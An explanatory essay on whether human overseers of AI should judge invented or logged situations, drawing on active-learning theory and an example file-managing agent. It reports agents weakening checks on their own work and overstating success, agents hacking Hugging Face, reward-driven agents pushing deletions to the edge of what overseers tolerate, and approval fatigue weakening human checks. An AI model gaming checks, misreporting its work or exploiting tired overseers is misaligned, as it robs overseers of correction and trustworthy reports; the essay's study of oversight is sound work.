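# Should overseers be asked to judge situations an AI system invents rather than encounters?

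## Encountered and invented situations in the oversight of AI

Developers depend on people to judge what AI systems do, and use these judgements to train a system, test it before release and approve particular actions once it is in use. For example, a person might pick the better of two draft replies, or allow or refuse a command that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer over many steps) is about to run. The person who judges is the overseer, each case they judge is a query, and their answer is a verdict, which may be a label, a rating or a choice between two options.

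Nobody can judge everything an AI system does, so somebody or something has to choose which situations to ask overseers about. Encountered situations come from records such as past conversations, logs of finished tasks, and runs in a training environment. Invented situations are made up, and may or may not be ones that could ever occur. Inventing situations is attractive because records contain only what has already happened, and the failures that worry people most may not have happened yet. But an overseer may not know what to make of an invented situation, or may judge it well and settle a question that never comes up.

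### Why verdicts are scarce

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers the figures that leading AI companies publish about their own agents. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Each week, automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of agents' runs), or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people look at about a millionth of what the agents do, or less.

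Hiring more readers would help, but probably less than one would hope. Careful labelling was slow long before there were AI agents to oversee. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking the individual sounds in one minute of speech takes nearly seven hours, and agents' transcripts can be far longer than a minute of speech. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the investigation after a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word-fragments long. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to hand much of the reading to other AI models, which they warned were often unreliable.

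People also become less attentive as they answer more requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, a drop of that size suggests that asking more questions can make each answer less reliable.

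Most of what an overseer could look at is uneventful. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used AI judges to assess 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its own work, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In the internal traffic of Transluce, the organisation behind the study, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. An overseer who read 50 random sessions from the public collection would expect to find about one severe case of each kind. At Transluce's 0.1% rate for overstated success, they would need to read about a thousand sessions to expect one case.

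So it matters a great deal which cases an overseer sees. A toy problem from Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* shows why. Suppose an overseer would let an agent delete any draft older than some cutoff and would protect anything newer, but nobody has written the cutoff down. There are 1,000 drafts, sorted by age. Random queries would mostly land on drafts that are plainly old or plainly new. A program could instead ask about the middle draft, then about the middle of whichever half is still in doubt, and so on. It would find the cutoff after about ten verdicts, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 to about one, and the other 990 verdicts could be inferred from those ten. The search closes in on boundary cases, which are so near the line between two verdicts that a small change would flip the answer.

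Real problems seldom have a single cutoff, so the gains are smaller. In Settles's example, a program learns to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time if it had requested labels for the posts it was least certain how to classify, and 73% if it had requested them for random posts.

### Pools, streams and synthesis

Active learning is the study of programs that choose their own questions, and Settles sorts its methods by where the questions come from.

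In pool-based querying, the program starts with a large pool of encountered situations that nobody has judged. It scores each one by how useful the overseer's answer would be, using a rule called the acquisition function, and asks the overseer to judge the one with the highest score. Uncertainty is a common score, as in the baseball example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of how developers train chat models on people's preferences, describes the choice of questions in the same way, with a pool of possible comparisons, a score for each, and a limited budget for human answers.

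In stream-based querying, situations arrive one at a time and the program decides immediately whether to ask about each one. A monitor that scans each incoming transcript and passes a few on to a person works this way. The program cannot rank the whole collection before it chooses, but it doesn't need to store the situations, and it can act while a situation is still happening. Here too, the queries are encountered situations.

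In query synthesis, the program constructs cases from scratch. Learning theorists call the resulting questions membership queries because the original question was whether an item belonged to a set. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, formally state how this differs from pool-based learning. A pool-based learner may ask only about items in a sample from the real distribution of cases, whereas a synthesizing learner may ask about any point in the space of possible inputs and may base each question on all the earlier answers. For a program that reads images, a possible input is any arrangement of pixels.

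This freedom caused problems in practice. When researchers tried synthesis on handwriting, many of the images were hybrids that people could not recognise as any character. Settles thought synthesis was more promising where an experiment supplies the answer. His example is a laboratory robot that designed its own growth experiments on yeast and spent a hundredth as much on materials as random experiments would have cost. Yeast either grows or fails to grow in any mixture the robot prepares, whereas a person may be unable to classify an invented example. For years, pools and streams therefore looked like the sensible choice whenever a person had to answer.

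Language models have reopened the question of whether overseers should judge invented cases, because the cases these models invent are at least readable. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys a shift from picking cases out of a fixed pool towards writing new ones on demand. Some of the methods it covers produce entirely new examples, while others paraphrase existing ones or change a detail to create a contrast. An invented case that changes an encountered one only slightly is called a local query, and it is partly invented and partly encountered.

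### An agent that manages a company's files

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its shared drives. Staff send it instructions, and it renames, moves, archives, shares and deletes documents. It logs everything.

One query comes from the log. An employee in marketing asked the agent to free up space, and the agent proposed to delete 212 old drafts that nobody had opened for two years, after checking that a final version of each existed elsewhere. The overseer has to decide whether the agent should go ahead. To do so, the overseer can open the folder and, if necessary, call the employee.

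An editing program changes one fact in that entry, so that one of the 212 files is now the only copy of a signed contract. The request, the folder and the other files stay the same. The overseer is then asked whether the agent should still go ahead with the whole batch. This is a local query. If the overseer approves the original and refuses the edited version, the two verdicts together are good evidence of where the overseer's limit lies, and better evidence than either verdict alone.

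A language model writes the last query without basing it on a log entry, and nothing in the log resembles it. While tidying the finance drive, the agent finds what look like payments to a supplier that does not exist. The day before an audit, the finance director tells it to delete the folder. Should the agent obey, refuse, or refuse and tell someone, and if so, whom?

For short, these are the old drafts, the lone contract and the audit.

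### Who invents the case, and what the verdict is for

Someone in the company's legal department could have written the audit query instead. They would know what auditors look for, but people write slowly and tend to think of failures they have already heard about. A second model could write thousands of such cases overnight, but without some view into the file agent, it would have to guess which ones the agent would find hard. The file agent itself has the best access to its own uncertainty, but it would also be choosing what its overseers see of it, which is a strange position for a system under examination.

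Writing a case and judging it are separate steps, as Xia and colleagues treat them, and a person or a model can do either. The concern here is with arrangements in which a person still judges the case.

Verdicts also serve different purposes, and a set of cases that suits one purpose may be useless for another. In training, developers use verdicts to change the system, either directly or by building a reward model, which learns to predict how an overseer would score behaviour and then stands in for the overseer. A training set can over-represent some kinds of case to any degree, provided that the system behaves better afterwards. If the file agent never errs on old drafts, there is little point in asking overseers about them again.

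When verdicts are used to estimate how the system will behave, the proportions of different situations in the test matter. They need to be compared with the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of situation occurs once the system is in use. Suppose a test contains 50 cases like the old drafts and 50 like the audit, and overseers find no errors in the first group and 20 in the second. The agent has failed 20% of the test. But if situations like the audit make up one in 100,000 of its real tasks, its real error rate is about four in a million. The correction is simple, but it requires knowing how often such situations occur in use, and inventing cases doesn't provide that information.

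The audit cases can still matter despite their low rate. On the ten-point scale of harm that Anthropic used to grade real sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and a company may reasonably care more about a few sevens than about any number of zeros. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) observe that the usual tests before release mix synthetic, handwritten and deliberately difficult real prompts. Developers use these tests both to see how a model copes with situations that hardly ever arise and to learn which misbehaviours will occur and how often. Williams and colleagues would keep such tests for the rare situations and use real conversations to forecast the frequencies.

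Approval is simpler in one respect, because nobody has to choose where the cases come from. The overseer allows or refuses whatever action the agent is about to take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents as they run, because developers cannot list every sequence of actions, or every failure, in advance. That may be right about the limits of testing, but it means relying heavily on the kind of verdict that the paid testers got wrong more than four times in five.

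### Two tests for a query

Dasgupta preferred drawing queries from a pool to synthesising them because invented queries can be "bewildering for a human to classify", and because the answers may not generalise well when the queries do not come from the real distribution of cases. Any query, encountered or invented, can be checked for both problems.

The first test is whether a person can answer reliably. At a minimum, an overseer should give the same verdict a week later, and well-informed overseers should mostly agree. If the question has a correct answer, their verdicts should also match it.

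The second test is whether the answer applies to situations that will occur. Wang and Dughmi show that if a learner knows nothing about the real distribution, all the cases that arise in practice may lie outside the region it asked about, which makes even correct answers useless. They propose giving the learner real cases, without verdicts, so that it can learn roughly which kinds of cases occur. The invented case itself never has to happen. Nobody may ever leave a signed contract among those particular drafts, but files that exist in only one copy are common on company drives, and the verdict on the contract carries over to them. For estimation, the cases must also appear in roughly their real proportions, or with weights that correct for the difference.

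A query can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a model invents an employee who, as a joke, tells the file agent to delete the only copy of the payroll. Every overseer will immediately reject the instruction. But employees are unlikely to send it, and rejecting it does little to help with the requests that do cause damage, which tend to look reasonable.

The opposite failure is a wrong verdict on a situation the AI system did encounter. For example, a log of 4,000 steps might show that at step 2,310 the agent made a confidential folder visible to the whole company. This has happened and may well happen again, so a sound verdict would be useful, but an overseer who skims the log and approves it gets the verdict wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which people who checked agents' work from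 a detailed display of the steps missed small errors with large effects. The audit may also fail the first test. Embezzlement does happen, but two sensible people could easily disagree about this case because the overseer has only one paragraph to go on and cannot tell whether the payments were fraudulent or what the law requires.

Encountered situations may also fail the second test. If the company moves to a new storage system, or replaces the agent with a newer model that makes different mistakes, some of the situations in last year's log will no longer arise.

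The tests also conflict for both sources, because the queries that would teach a program most, if the answers were dependable, are often the ones people answer least dependably. The search through the 1,000 drafts ends among files whose age is almost exactly at the cutoff, where an overseer may well give different answers in the morning and the afternoon. A pool limits the problem because it holds only so many cases that close to the line, whereas a program that writes its own cases can always produce a closer one.

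## What invented questions can teach if every answer is right

Most theorems about invented queries assume that every answer is right, so they cover how much the answers can teach but not how reliable overseers are. Under this assumption, inventing queries can be enormously powerful, although some of that power is of a kind overseers don't much need.

### Learning from random examples

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the standard model of learning from examples in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, introduces it with the example of a child and a picture book. An adult tells the child which pictures show a dog, and the child then has to recognise dogs in unlabelled pictures.

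In the model, cases arrive at random from a distribution that the learning program is not given. Each comes with a correct yes-or-no verdict, and all the verdicts follow one fixed rule from a class of rules that the program is given. The program then produces its own rule, whose error is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a fresh case from the same distribution. The program succeeds if, whatever the distribution, this error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a rule is "probably approximately correct", which gives PAC learning its name. The program needs the allowance ε because rare cases may never turn up, and the allowance δ because it may draw an unrepresentative sample.

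If the class contains N rules, then (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) random examples are enough. A rule whose error exceeds ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so with that many examples, the probability that any such rule fits them all is at most δ. The program can therefore output any rule that fits all the examples.

The guarantee holds only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the examples. Servedio illustrates this with an animal that has learned which plants to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

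Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied programs that ask membership queries instead of waiting for examples, and assumed every answer is correct. In one of her examples, a program learns the rule for when one poker hand beats another by making up pairs of hands and asking whether the first hand wins.

Angluin also allowed equivalence queries, in which the program proposes a whole rule and is either told that it is right or given a case where it fails. She doubted that a human expert could answer these, but the program can instead test its rule on random cases with known correct verdicts. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of cases would match the correct verdicts on all of 300 random cases less than 5% of the time.

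### Twenty features and twenty questions

Suppose the company with the file agent describes every file by 20 yes/no features, such as whether a final version exists elsewhere and whether two years have passed since anyone opened it. The agent may delete a file only if it has all the required features (an AND rule), but nobody has written down which features those are.

Monteleoni's lecture slides *Active Learning* (2006) describe the method. The program invents a file that has every feature except one and asks whether the agent may delete it. If the answer is no, the missing feature is required. Twenty such questions pick out the right rule from about a million candidates. No method can always do it with fewer, because in the worst case a yes-or-no answer eliminates at most half of the remaining candidates.

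If each feature is present in a random half of all files, the program would have to draw about a million files, on average, to encounter any particular one of these 20 files.

But random examples can teach the rule without those files. About 170 random verdicts are enough, by the formula above, for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, and about 17,000 are enough for 0.1%. Exactness is also less valuable than it looks when features are set by coin flips. If ten features are required, only one file in 1,024 has them all, so a program that refused every deletion would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Knowing the exact rule is worth much more on a drive full of files with nearly all the features, because there the verdict often depends on a single one.

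The method also depends on knowing what sort of rule to expect. If the rule may require some features to be absent, Angluin proves that a program may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions for n features, which is 1,048,575 for 20. This is because the rule might allow only one combination of features, in which case each "no" eliminates just one candidate. If the program can start from a real file in the log that an overseer has approved for deletion, twenty invented questions are enough again. It changes each of the file's features in turn and sees which changes turn the yes into a no.

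### Rules that queries make learnable

Theorists call a problem efficiently solvable if the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. By that standard, membership queries make it possible to learn several important classes of rule that nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random examples alone.

A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and moves between a limited number of states. An automaton could describe which sequences of actions the file agent may take. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no questions about features. A DNF formula is a list of alternative AND rules, any one of which is enough for a yes. A junta is a rule that depends on only a few features. The table gives the best computing times Servedio reports for n features.

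| Kind of rule | With membership queries | From random examples alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | Efficient | No efficient method exists if certain problems related to factoring are hard |
| Decision tree with s leaves | Efficient | n to a power proportional to log s |
| Junta on k features | Efficient in n and 2ᵏ | About nᵏ |
| DNF formula, all combinations of features equally likely | Efficient | n to a power proportional to log(n/ε) |

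The methods for automata and for decision trees under arbitrary distributions also need counterexamples to proposed rules, which random cases can supply. An automaton, like the lock, may accept only one sequence, and without counterexamples, membership queries could take an extremely long time to find it.

Recent work has barely changed the right-hand column. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026) still lists membership queries as the only known way to learn DNF formulas efficiently on an ordinary computer, even when all combinations are equally likely. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows that juntas and decision trees are hard to learn from random examples if certain systems of noisy equations are very hard to solve, an assumption used in cryptography.

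Membership queries don't always help. Servedio cites a proof by Angluin and Kharitonov that, under a plausible cryptographic assumption, if DNF formulas can't be learned efficiently from random examples drawn from an arbitrary distribution, adding membership queries won't make it possible.

The table counts computing time, but a company with overworked overseers is short of verdicts. Suppose a rule depends on three features out of 1,000. To find them with queries, a program starts from two files with different verdicts and invents a file that takes half of the differing features from each. The verdict on that file shows which half to search next, and about ten such questions isolate one feature that matters. Without queries, the obvious method is to try all 166 million sets of three features, which takes a lot of computing but few verdicts. The PAC formula gives about 275 random examples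 for an error of 10%. Inventing files might reduce that to a few dozen, which is useful but a far smaller reduction than the difference in computing time suggests.

### A cut-off with a gap in the records

When counting verdicts, it is better to compare invention with a well-chosen pool. Suppose the overseer would let the agent delete a draft if a large enough share of its text also appears in the final version, and the program has to find the cut-off, between 0 and 1, to within 0.001. It would need thousands of verdicts on randomly chosen cases to be likely to get one that close on each side of the cut-off. If it halves the range with each question, as in the search through the 1,000 drafts, it needs about ten.

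The system doesn't have to invent any of these questions if its log is full enough. With 1,000 drafts spread evenly along the line, one is always close to the point the system would ask about. For thresholds, Wang and Dughmi find that inventing questions reduces the number needed by at most a constant factor, since that number grows with the logarithm of 1/ε either way.

Now suppose the log contains no drafts between 0.4 and 0.6, and the cut-off lies in that range. Pool-based querying can establish that the agent must not delete at 0.4 and may delete at 0.6, but the log has no drafts that would narrow the range further. Eight invented drafts, each halving the remaining range, would narrow it from 0.2 to less than 0.001.

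Whether those eight verdicts are useful depends on which drafts the agent sees later. If 1,000 drafts drawn at random from its real work include none in the gap, then probably fewer than three in 1,000 future drafts will fall there, so long as the work stays the same. The agent could guess on all of them and hardly change its error rate. But if the company adopts a writing tool that produces heavily revised drafts, many may fall in the gap, and the eight questions will have been well worth asking. Because they take little effort to answer, they are also worth asking if a wrong deletion would do serious harm, even if such drafts are rare.

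### Where a pool cannot keep up

Choosing questions from a pool and inventing them are no longer equally effective once a rule depends on two quantities. Dasgupta imagines cases arranged around a circle, with a straight line separating the two verdicts. If there are 1,000 cases, a line can separate any one of them from the other 999. When the agent may act in all cases but one, a program restricted to the pool gets almost no information from each yes, and in the worst case it has to query every case.

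A program that invents its questions can ask about points off the circle. The line that cuts off one case also divides the rest of the plane, and the refused region widens with distance, so one question about a distant point can test many possible lines at once. Wang and Dughmi prove that, for rules of this kind, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/ε when the program chooses them from a pool, but only with the logarithm of 1/ε when it invents them.

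They also show that inventing questions loses this advantage over choosing them from a pool when the verdict is "no" only within a short stretch of a line, because questions outside that stretch give no hint of where it is. Some failures of AI agents may be like this. If the file agent misbehaves only under one odd combination of circumstances and behaves normally in all similar situations, a program can't use verdicts on those situations to find the failure.

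Pools do better on average than in the worst case. Dasgupta shows that if someone picks the line at random from all those that divide the circle differently, the expected number of pool questions again grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. The hard rules are the ones where one verdict is very rare, but they are also the most important ones when the rare verdict means the agent is about to do damage.

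Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, study this problem for rules that weigh many quantities, each following a bell curve. If there are d quantities and the rarer verdict occurs with frequency p, a pool-based program needs roughly d/p verdicts unless its pool is astronomically large, in which case the pool contains something close to any case the program could invent. A program with membership queries needs roughly 1/p verdicts to find its first example of the rarer kind, and then a number roughly proportional to d. For 100 quantities and a verdict that occurs once in 1,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms, the pool-based program needs 100,000 verdicts and the program with membership queries needs about 1,100.

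About 1,000 of those 1,100 are used to find the first rare case, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the program can skip this search if existing data include a few examples. Invention again works best when it starts from encountered cases: given a few real disasters, a program could map their limits with a modest number of invented variations. Finding the first disaster by inventing situations may take about as many questions as waiting to encounter one.

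### Questions tied to real cases

Pool-based theory connects the questions to the situations in which mistakes will count, which the original theory of membership queries did not do. A program that chooses its own questions would naturally try to eliminate candidate rules as fast as possible. But as Monteleoni explains, two rules that look very different may agree on almost every real case, while two that look alike may often disagree, so a program could eliminate most of the candidates and still have a high error rate.

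One remedy is query-by-committee. The program draws a real case, picks two of the remaining rules at random, and asks for a verdict only if they disagree. It therefore asks many questions about rules that often disagree on real cases and none about rules that differ only on impossible files.

A program that identifies the rule exactly avoids Dasgupta's objection that answers to synthesised queries may not generalise to real cases. This is a real argument for inventing situations, because the result of the 20 questions about the AND rule holds for every possible mixture of files, including next year's, whereas a PAC guarantee no longer holds when the mixture changes.

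This result holds only if the overseer's judgement follows a rule of the expected kind. Suppose the overseer applies an AND rule to everything except payroll files, which the agent must never delete, and none of the 20 features marks a file as payroll. The program will finish its questions with a complete rule and no sign that it has missed anything. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) cites a proof that membership queries do not help in general when the verdicts may not fit any rule in the class and the distribution could be anything. The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues tolerates an imperfect fit, but it relies on knowing that the quantities follow bell curves.

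### A correct answer to any question

The proofs assume that every question has a correct answer and that the overseer gives it, so they don't address Dasgupta's other objection, that people would find invented queries bewildering.

Even in the AND example, some questions may have no right answer. Each question is about a file with 19 of 20 features, and some features may be impossible to combine, such as "contains no text" and "duplicates a passage in the final version". Angluin described a related difficulty in 1988. A program might be unable to produce a realistic X-ray of a tumour with particular features for a doctor to judge.

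These methods also tolerate few mistakes. If an overseer has an independent 95% chance of answering each of the 20 questions correctly, the chance of getting the whole rule right is only 36%. Methods that use large random samples can tolerate more mistakes. Servedio describes one that learns AND rules even when random errors flip a fixed share of the verdicts, as long as that share is below half. A program could ask the overseer each invented question several times, but that would help little if the overseer had misunderstood the question.

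The questions that speed up learning the most also tend to be the strangest. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2018), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, observe that most of the algorithms they know of rely heavily on queries far from any real case, which is why they study local queries instead. If every answer were right, a program learning the rules that Diakonikolas and colleagues consider could find the rare verdict quickly by asking about extremely distant points. They reject that method because a tiny amount of noise would ruin it. Real cases almost never lie so far out, so an overseer could misjudge every one of these points and still have a nearly perfect record on real cases. Such a record is therefore no evidence that the overseer's answers about distant points are correct, and the proofs' guarantees don't apply without correct answers.

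## People asked to label machine-made examples

In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991), the computer scientist Eric Baum proposed training neural networks with invented queries. He wrote that answers to such queries seemed to be available for most problems of interest, for example from a human expert. A year later, Baum and a colleague, Kevin Lang, tried this on handwriting, with people answering the queries. It went so badly that many researchers concluded that invented queries, known as membership queries, were no use in practice.

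### Halving the line between two digits

Baum's algorithm starts with two real examples that have different verdicts, such as an image of a 5 and an image of a 7. A computer stores an image as a list of pixel brightnesses, so each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Somewhere along the straight line between the two points, the right answer has to change from 5 to 7. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, by Baum and Lang, describes how to find that place. The program asks for a label for the midpoint, then repeats this on the half that contains the change, as in the search through the 1,000 drafts. Ten answers locate the change to within a thousandth of the line's length.

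This gives one point on the boundary. The program needs n points to determine a flat boundary in n dimensions. It finds the others by moving a short distance from the first and searching again, then solves n equations. A 16-by-16-pixel image requires 256 points, or roughly 2,560 answers at ten per point.

The method worked very well when a computer programmed with the rule gave the answers. On one randomly generated network with 200 inputs, it reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. The usual training method ran for 150 hours and fitted only 90% of its training examples.

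People had a harder time, partly because the midpoint is a pixel-by-pixel average, which superimposes the two images at half strength. The program's first query is therefore a faint 5 with a faint 7 on top of it. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe a typical query as a random-looking blur and say that people's answers were very inconsistent. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, report that many of the images contained no recognisable character.

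Both accounts leave out an important detail of the task, which Bary (2015) includes in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* by quoting Lang and Baum's own description. Lang and Baum expected mistakes if they showed people one image after another to label, so they let people move along the line with a mouse and click on the image that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability". People were therefore looking for the exact point where a 5 stops being recognizable as a 5, which is a stranger task than labelling a blurry picture.

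Lang and Baum compared the resulting boundary with five others. Three came from standard methods trained on additional real digits, and all did better. The fourth was the plane halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. It used no labels beyond the first two and still did significantly better, so the program would have done better without people's later answers. Only the fifth, a randomly tilted plane through the midpoint, did worse. One plausible reason for the poor result is that the original algorithm looks for boundary points close together, and small errors in their positions tilt the plane through them a long way.

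Lang and Baum suggested that the question was beyond human competence. Bary thinks other researchers drew too broad a lesson from this, because finding the edge between two digits is not an intuitive task and other kinds of query might suit people better. Bary also objects that the program didn't use additional real digits. The objection is fair for the comparison with the standard methods, but it doesn't explain why the halfway plane did better, since that plane used no additional digits either.

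The experiment combined two difficulties, because the images were unnatural and the question was about a boundary. Angluin and colleagues cite work in psychology showing that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends, even for ordinary concepts. A better image generator should solve the problem if the unnatural images caused it, but if the boundary caused it, overseers would have similar trouble with real cases close to the boundary.

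Text looked even less promising than images. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, predicted that text made up by a learning program "probably would be uninterpretable by a human teacher". Their program instead chose among 319,463 real news headlines and requested labels for those it was least certain how to classify. This cut the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 500. The categories were rare (the rarest covered seven headlines in 10,000), so a random sample would have contained very few examples of them. But the labels came from the news agency's keywords, so Lewis and Gale didn't test whether people could label the headlines the program picked, let alone artificial ones.

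### Letting people say they don't know

Theorists responded by weakening the assumption that the person answers every question correctly. Angluin and colleagues let the person say "I don't know", though every yes or no is still correct. In their model, an adversary chooses which questions go unanswered, so the program can't assume they are unimportant, and repeating a question gets the same reply. The program may take longer when there are more cases the person can't label, and its final rule may classify those cases either way. Under these conditions, a program can still efficiently learn AND rules like the one for deletable files.

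Suppose the overseer can't say whether the agent may delete a file that lacks only feature 7. If the program has already ruled out feature 3 as a requirement, its next question can be about a file that lacks both features. The right answer is the same, and the overseer may find this file easier to picture.

Ignoring the unanswered cases makes more sense for handwriting than for agents. If nobody can tell whether a digit is a 5 or a 7, either reading will do. But an agent will either delete a folder or leave it alone even when its overseer doesn't know whether deleting it is allowed, so somebody has to choose the default.

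People also give wrong answers without realising it. Angluin and colleagues have a harsher model for this, in which the adversary makes some answers false. Programs can still learn finite automata and decision trees efficiently in this model, but only if something reliably supplies a counterexample whenever they propose a wrong rule. Random real cases are the obvious source of counterexamples, so a company would still need verdicts it could trust on some situations its system had encountered.

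An overseer who can't answer today may be able to answer later. In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, Huang, Li and colleagues start from studies in which people declined to label difficult cases until they had enough information to decide. Their analysis shows that a program can still learn from such people, though less efficiently. The audit may be one of these difficult cases. An overseer with no view on one suspicious instruction from a finance director might have a fairly settled view after reading five.

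### Questions that avoid the boundary

In the 1990s Avrim Blum and colleagues proposed a model in which people's answers near the boundary may be worthless. As Awasthi and colleagues describe it, answers are unreliable only in regions where real cases hardly ever occur. In the simplest version, any answer about a case within a distance r of the boundary may be wrong, all other answers are right, and no real case lies within that distance.

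Under these assumptions, a binary search still ends inside the strip where answers are unreliable, because answers outside it are correct. A boundary that stays inside the strip classifies every real case correctly, but a plane fitted to the endpoints of several searches could tilt out of it.

Questions can also avoid the strip. Suppose the agent may delete a file only if nobody has opened it for long enough and enough backup copies exist, but the program has to infer both limits. It has a real file x_pos that the overseer let the agent delete and a real file x_neg that the overseer protected. To find out whether x_neg broke one limit or both, the program has the overseer judge the point 2x_pos − x_neg, the reflection of x_neg through x_pos.

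Since x_pos is a real case, it lies at least r inside each limit. If x_neg broke both limits, its reflection would lie more than 2r inside both, and the overseer would reliably say yes. So if the overseer says no, x_neg must have broken only one limit, even if the reflection landed in the strip and the overseer said no by mistake.

For instance, say the overseer let the agent delete a file with four copies that had gone unopened for 24 months, and protected a file with six copies that had been opened three months ago. The reflected file has two copies and has gone unopened for 45 months. If the overseer protects the reflected file too, the recently opened file broke only one of the limits. The trick works only if the reflected file is possible. If the recently opened file had nine copies, its reflection would have minus one.

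### Whether real cases avoid it too

The guarantee fails if real cases fall in the strip. The assumption that they don't is roughly true for digits. People write digits to be read, and a 5 seldom looks much like a 7, so a wrong answer about something halfway between them does no harm. The assumption is less true for 4s and 9s, which can look alike when written in a hurry.

Many real sentences from film reviews are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. In *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification* (Schumann and Rehbein, 2019), a person asked to label random review sentences as positive or negative skipped 37% of them as neutral or uninterpretable.

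For an AI agent, the assumption could be true one year and false the next. The gap among the drafts in the company's log, for example, shows only that no such drafts have been logged yet, and it could fill up as soon as staff adopted a new writing tool.

Incentives could also push more cases into the strip near the boundary. If training rewards an agent for freeing up space, the agent may learn to delete as much as its overseers will tolerate, so that its proposals cluster just inside the limit. Employees may learn which requests go through and word theirs accordingly. Unreliable verdicts near the boundary, which were harmless when the company collected them, would then affect many of the agent's decisions.

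### Small changes to real cases

Awasthi and colleagues restrict the program to local queries, which are real examples with a few changes. In their example, a program learns to diagnose patients from their records. A record that the program composed freely might look like gibberish to any doctor, but a doctor could probably understand a real record with a few altered entries. The number of alterations they allow grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so they might allow about ten in a record with 1,000 features.

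They also assume that changing one feature makes a case at most some fixed factor rarer or more common. With a factor of two, ten changes could still make a case about a thousand times rarer, so a local query need not be typical. Under this assumption, local queries are enough to learn decision trees efficiently if the number of questions along any branch grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

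This assumption rules out an empty strip around the boundary. If neighbouring cases are about equally common and a single change can flip the verdict, cases just on either side of the boundary must occur too. Local queries therefore make an overseer more likely to understand the case, but they don't make a close call easier. The lone contract is easy to judge because the change matters a great deal. If the edit had instead changed "nobody has opened it for two years" to "nobody has opened it for 20 months", the overseer would have understood the case but might have given different answers on different days.

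Bary tested a related idea on 8,439 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as positive, negative or neutral. The workers had also marked the words that carried the feeling. With a tenth of the tweets, a program that used only the marked words was right about 77% of the tweets it called positive, compared with 71% for a program that used every tweet and ignored the markings. Bary treats marking a word as a broader way of asking whether changing that word would change the label. But nobody edited any tweets, so the result is better evidence for asking people to give their reasons than for asking them about invented cases.

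### Generated images

By 2017, programs could generate fairly convincing images. In *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, Zhu and Bento (2017) used this ability to revisit the problem of telling 5s from 7s. They used a generative adversarial network, which trains one program, the generator, to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Once trained, the generator turns any list of numbers into an image. Zhu and Bento searched for lists that produced images their classifier was very uncertain about, had people label these images in batches of ten, and retrained the classifier on the labels.

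Asking people to label generated images worked for digits, but people couldn't confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs. Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses, but still asked people to label only the images they could tell apart.

Whether the invented digits helped depended on the test. When the test digits came from a different collection, a classifier trained on 250 labels, mostly for invented images, was 76.4% accurate. Accuracy was 67.9% with the same number of labels for random real images, and only 70.4% with labels for all 11,000 real images. This is encouraging evidence that judgments about invented cases can prepare a system for changed circumstances. But the experiment used only two digits and a very simple classifier, and a different method with 5,000 real labels did slightly better, at 78.1%.

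When the test digits came from the same collection as the training digits, accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suspect that their program kept inventing almost identical images near the boundary, whereas a pool would have run out of them. An example from Freund and colleagues shows how serious this can be. Suppose the file agent needs one cut-off for drafts and another for spreadsheets. A program that asked only about drafts could halve the remaining possibilities with every question and never find out which spreadsheets the agent may delete. In the test on the other collection, Zhu and Bento got better results by inserting a batch of random real images after every five batches of invented ones.

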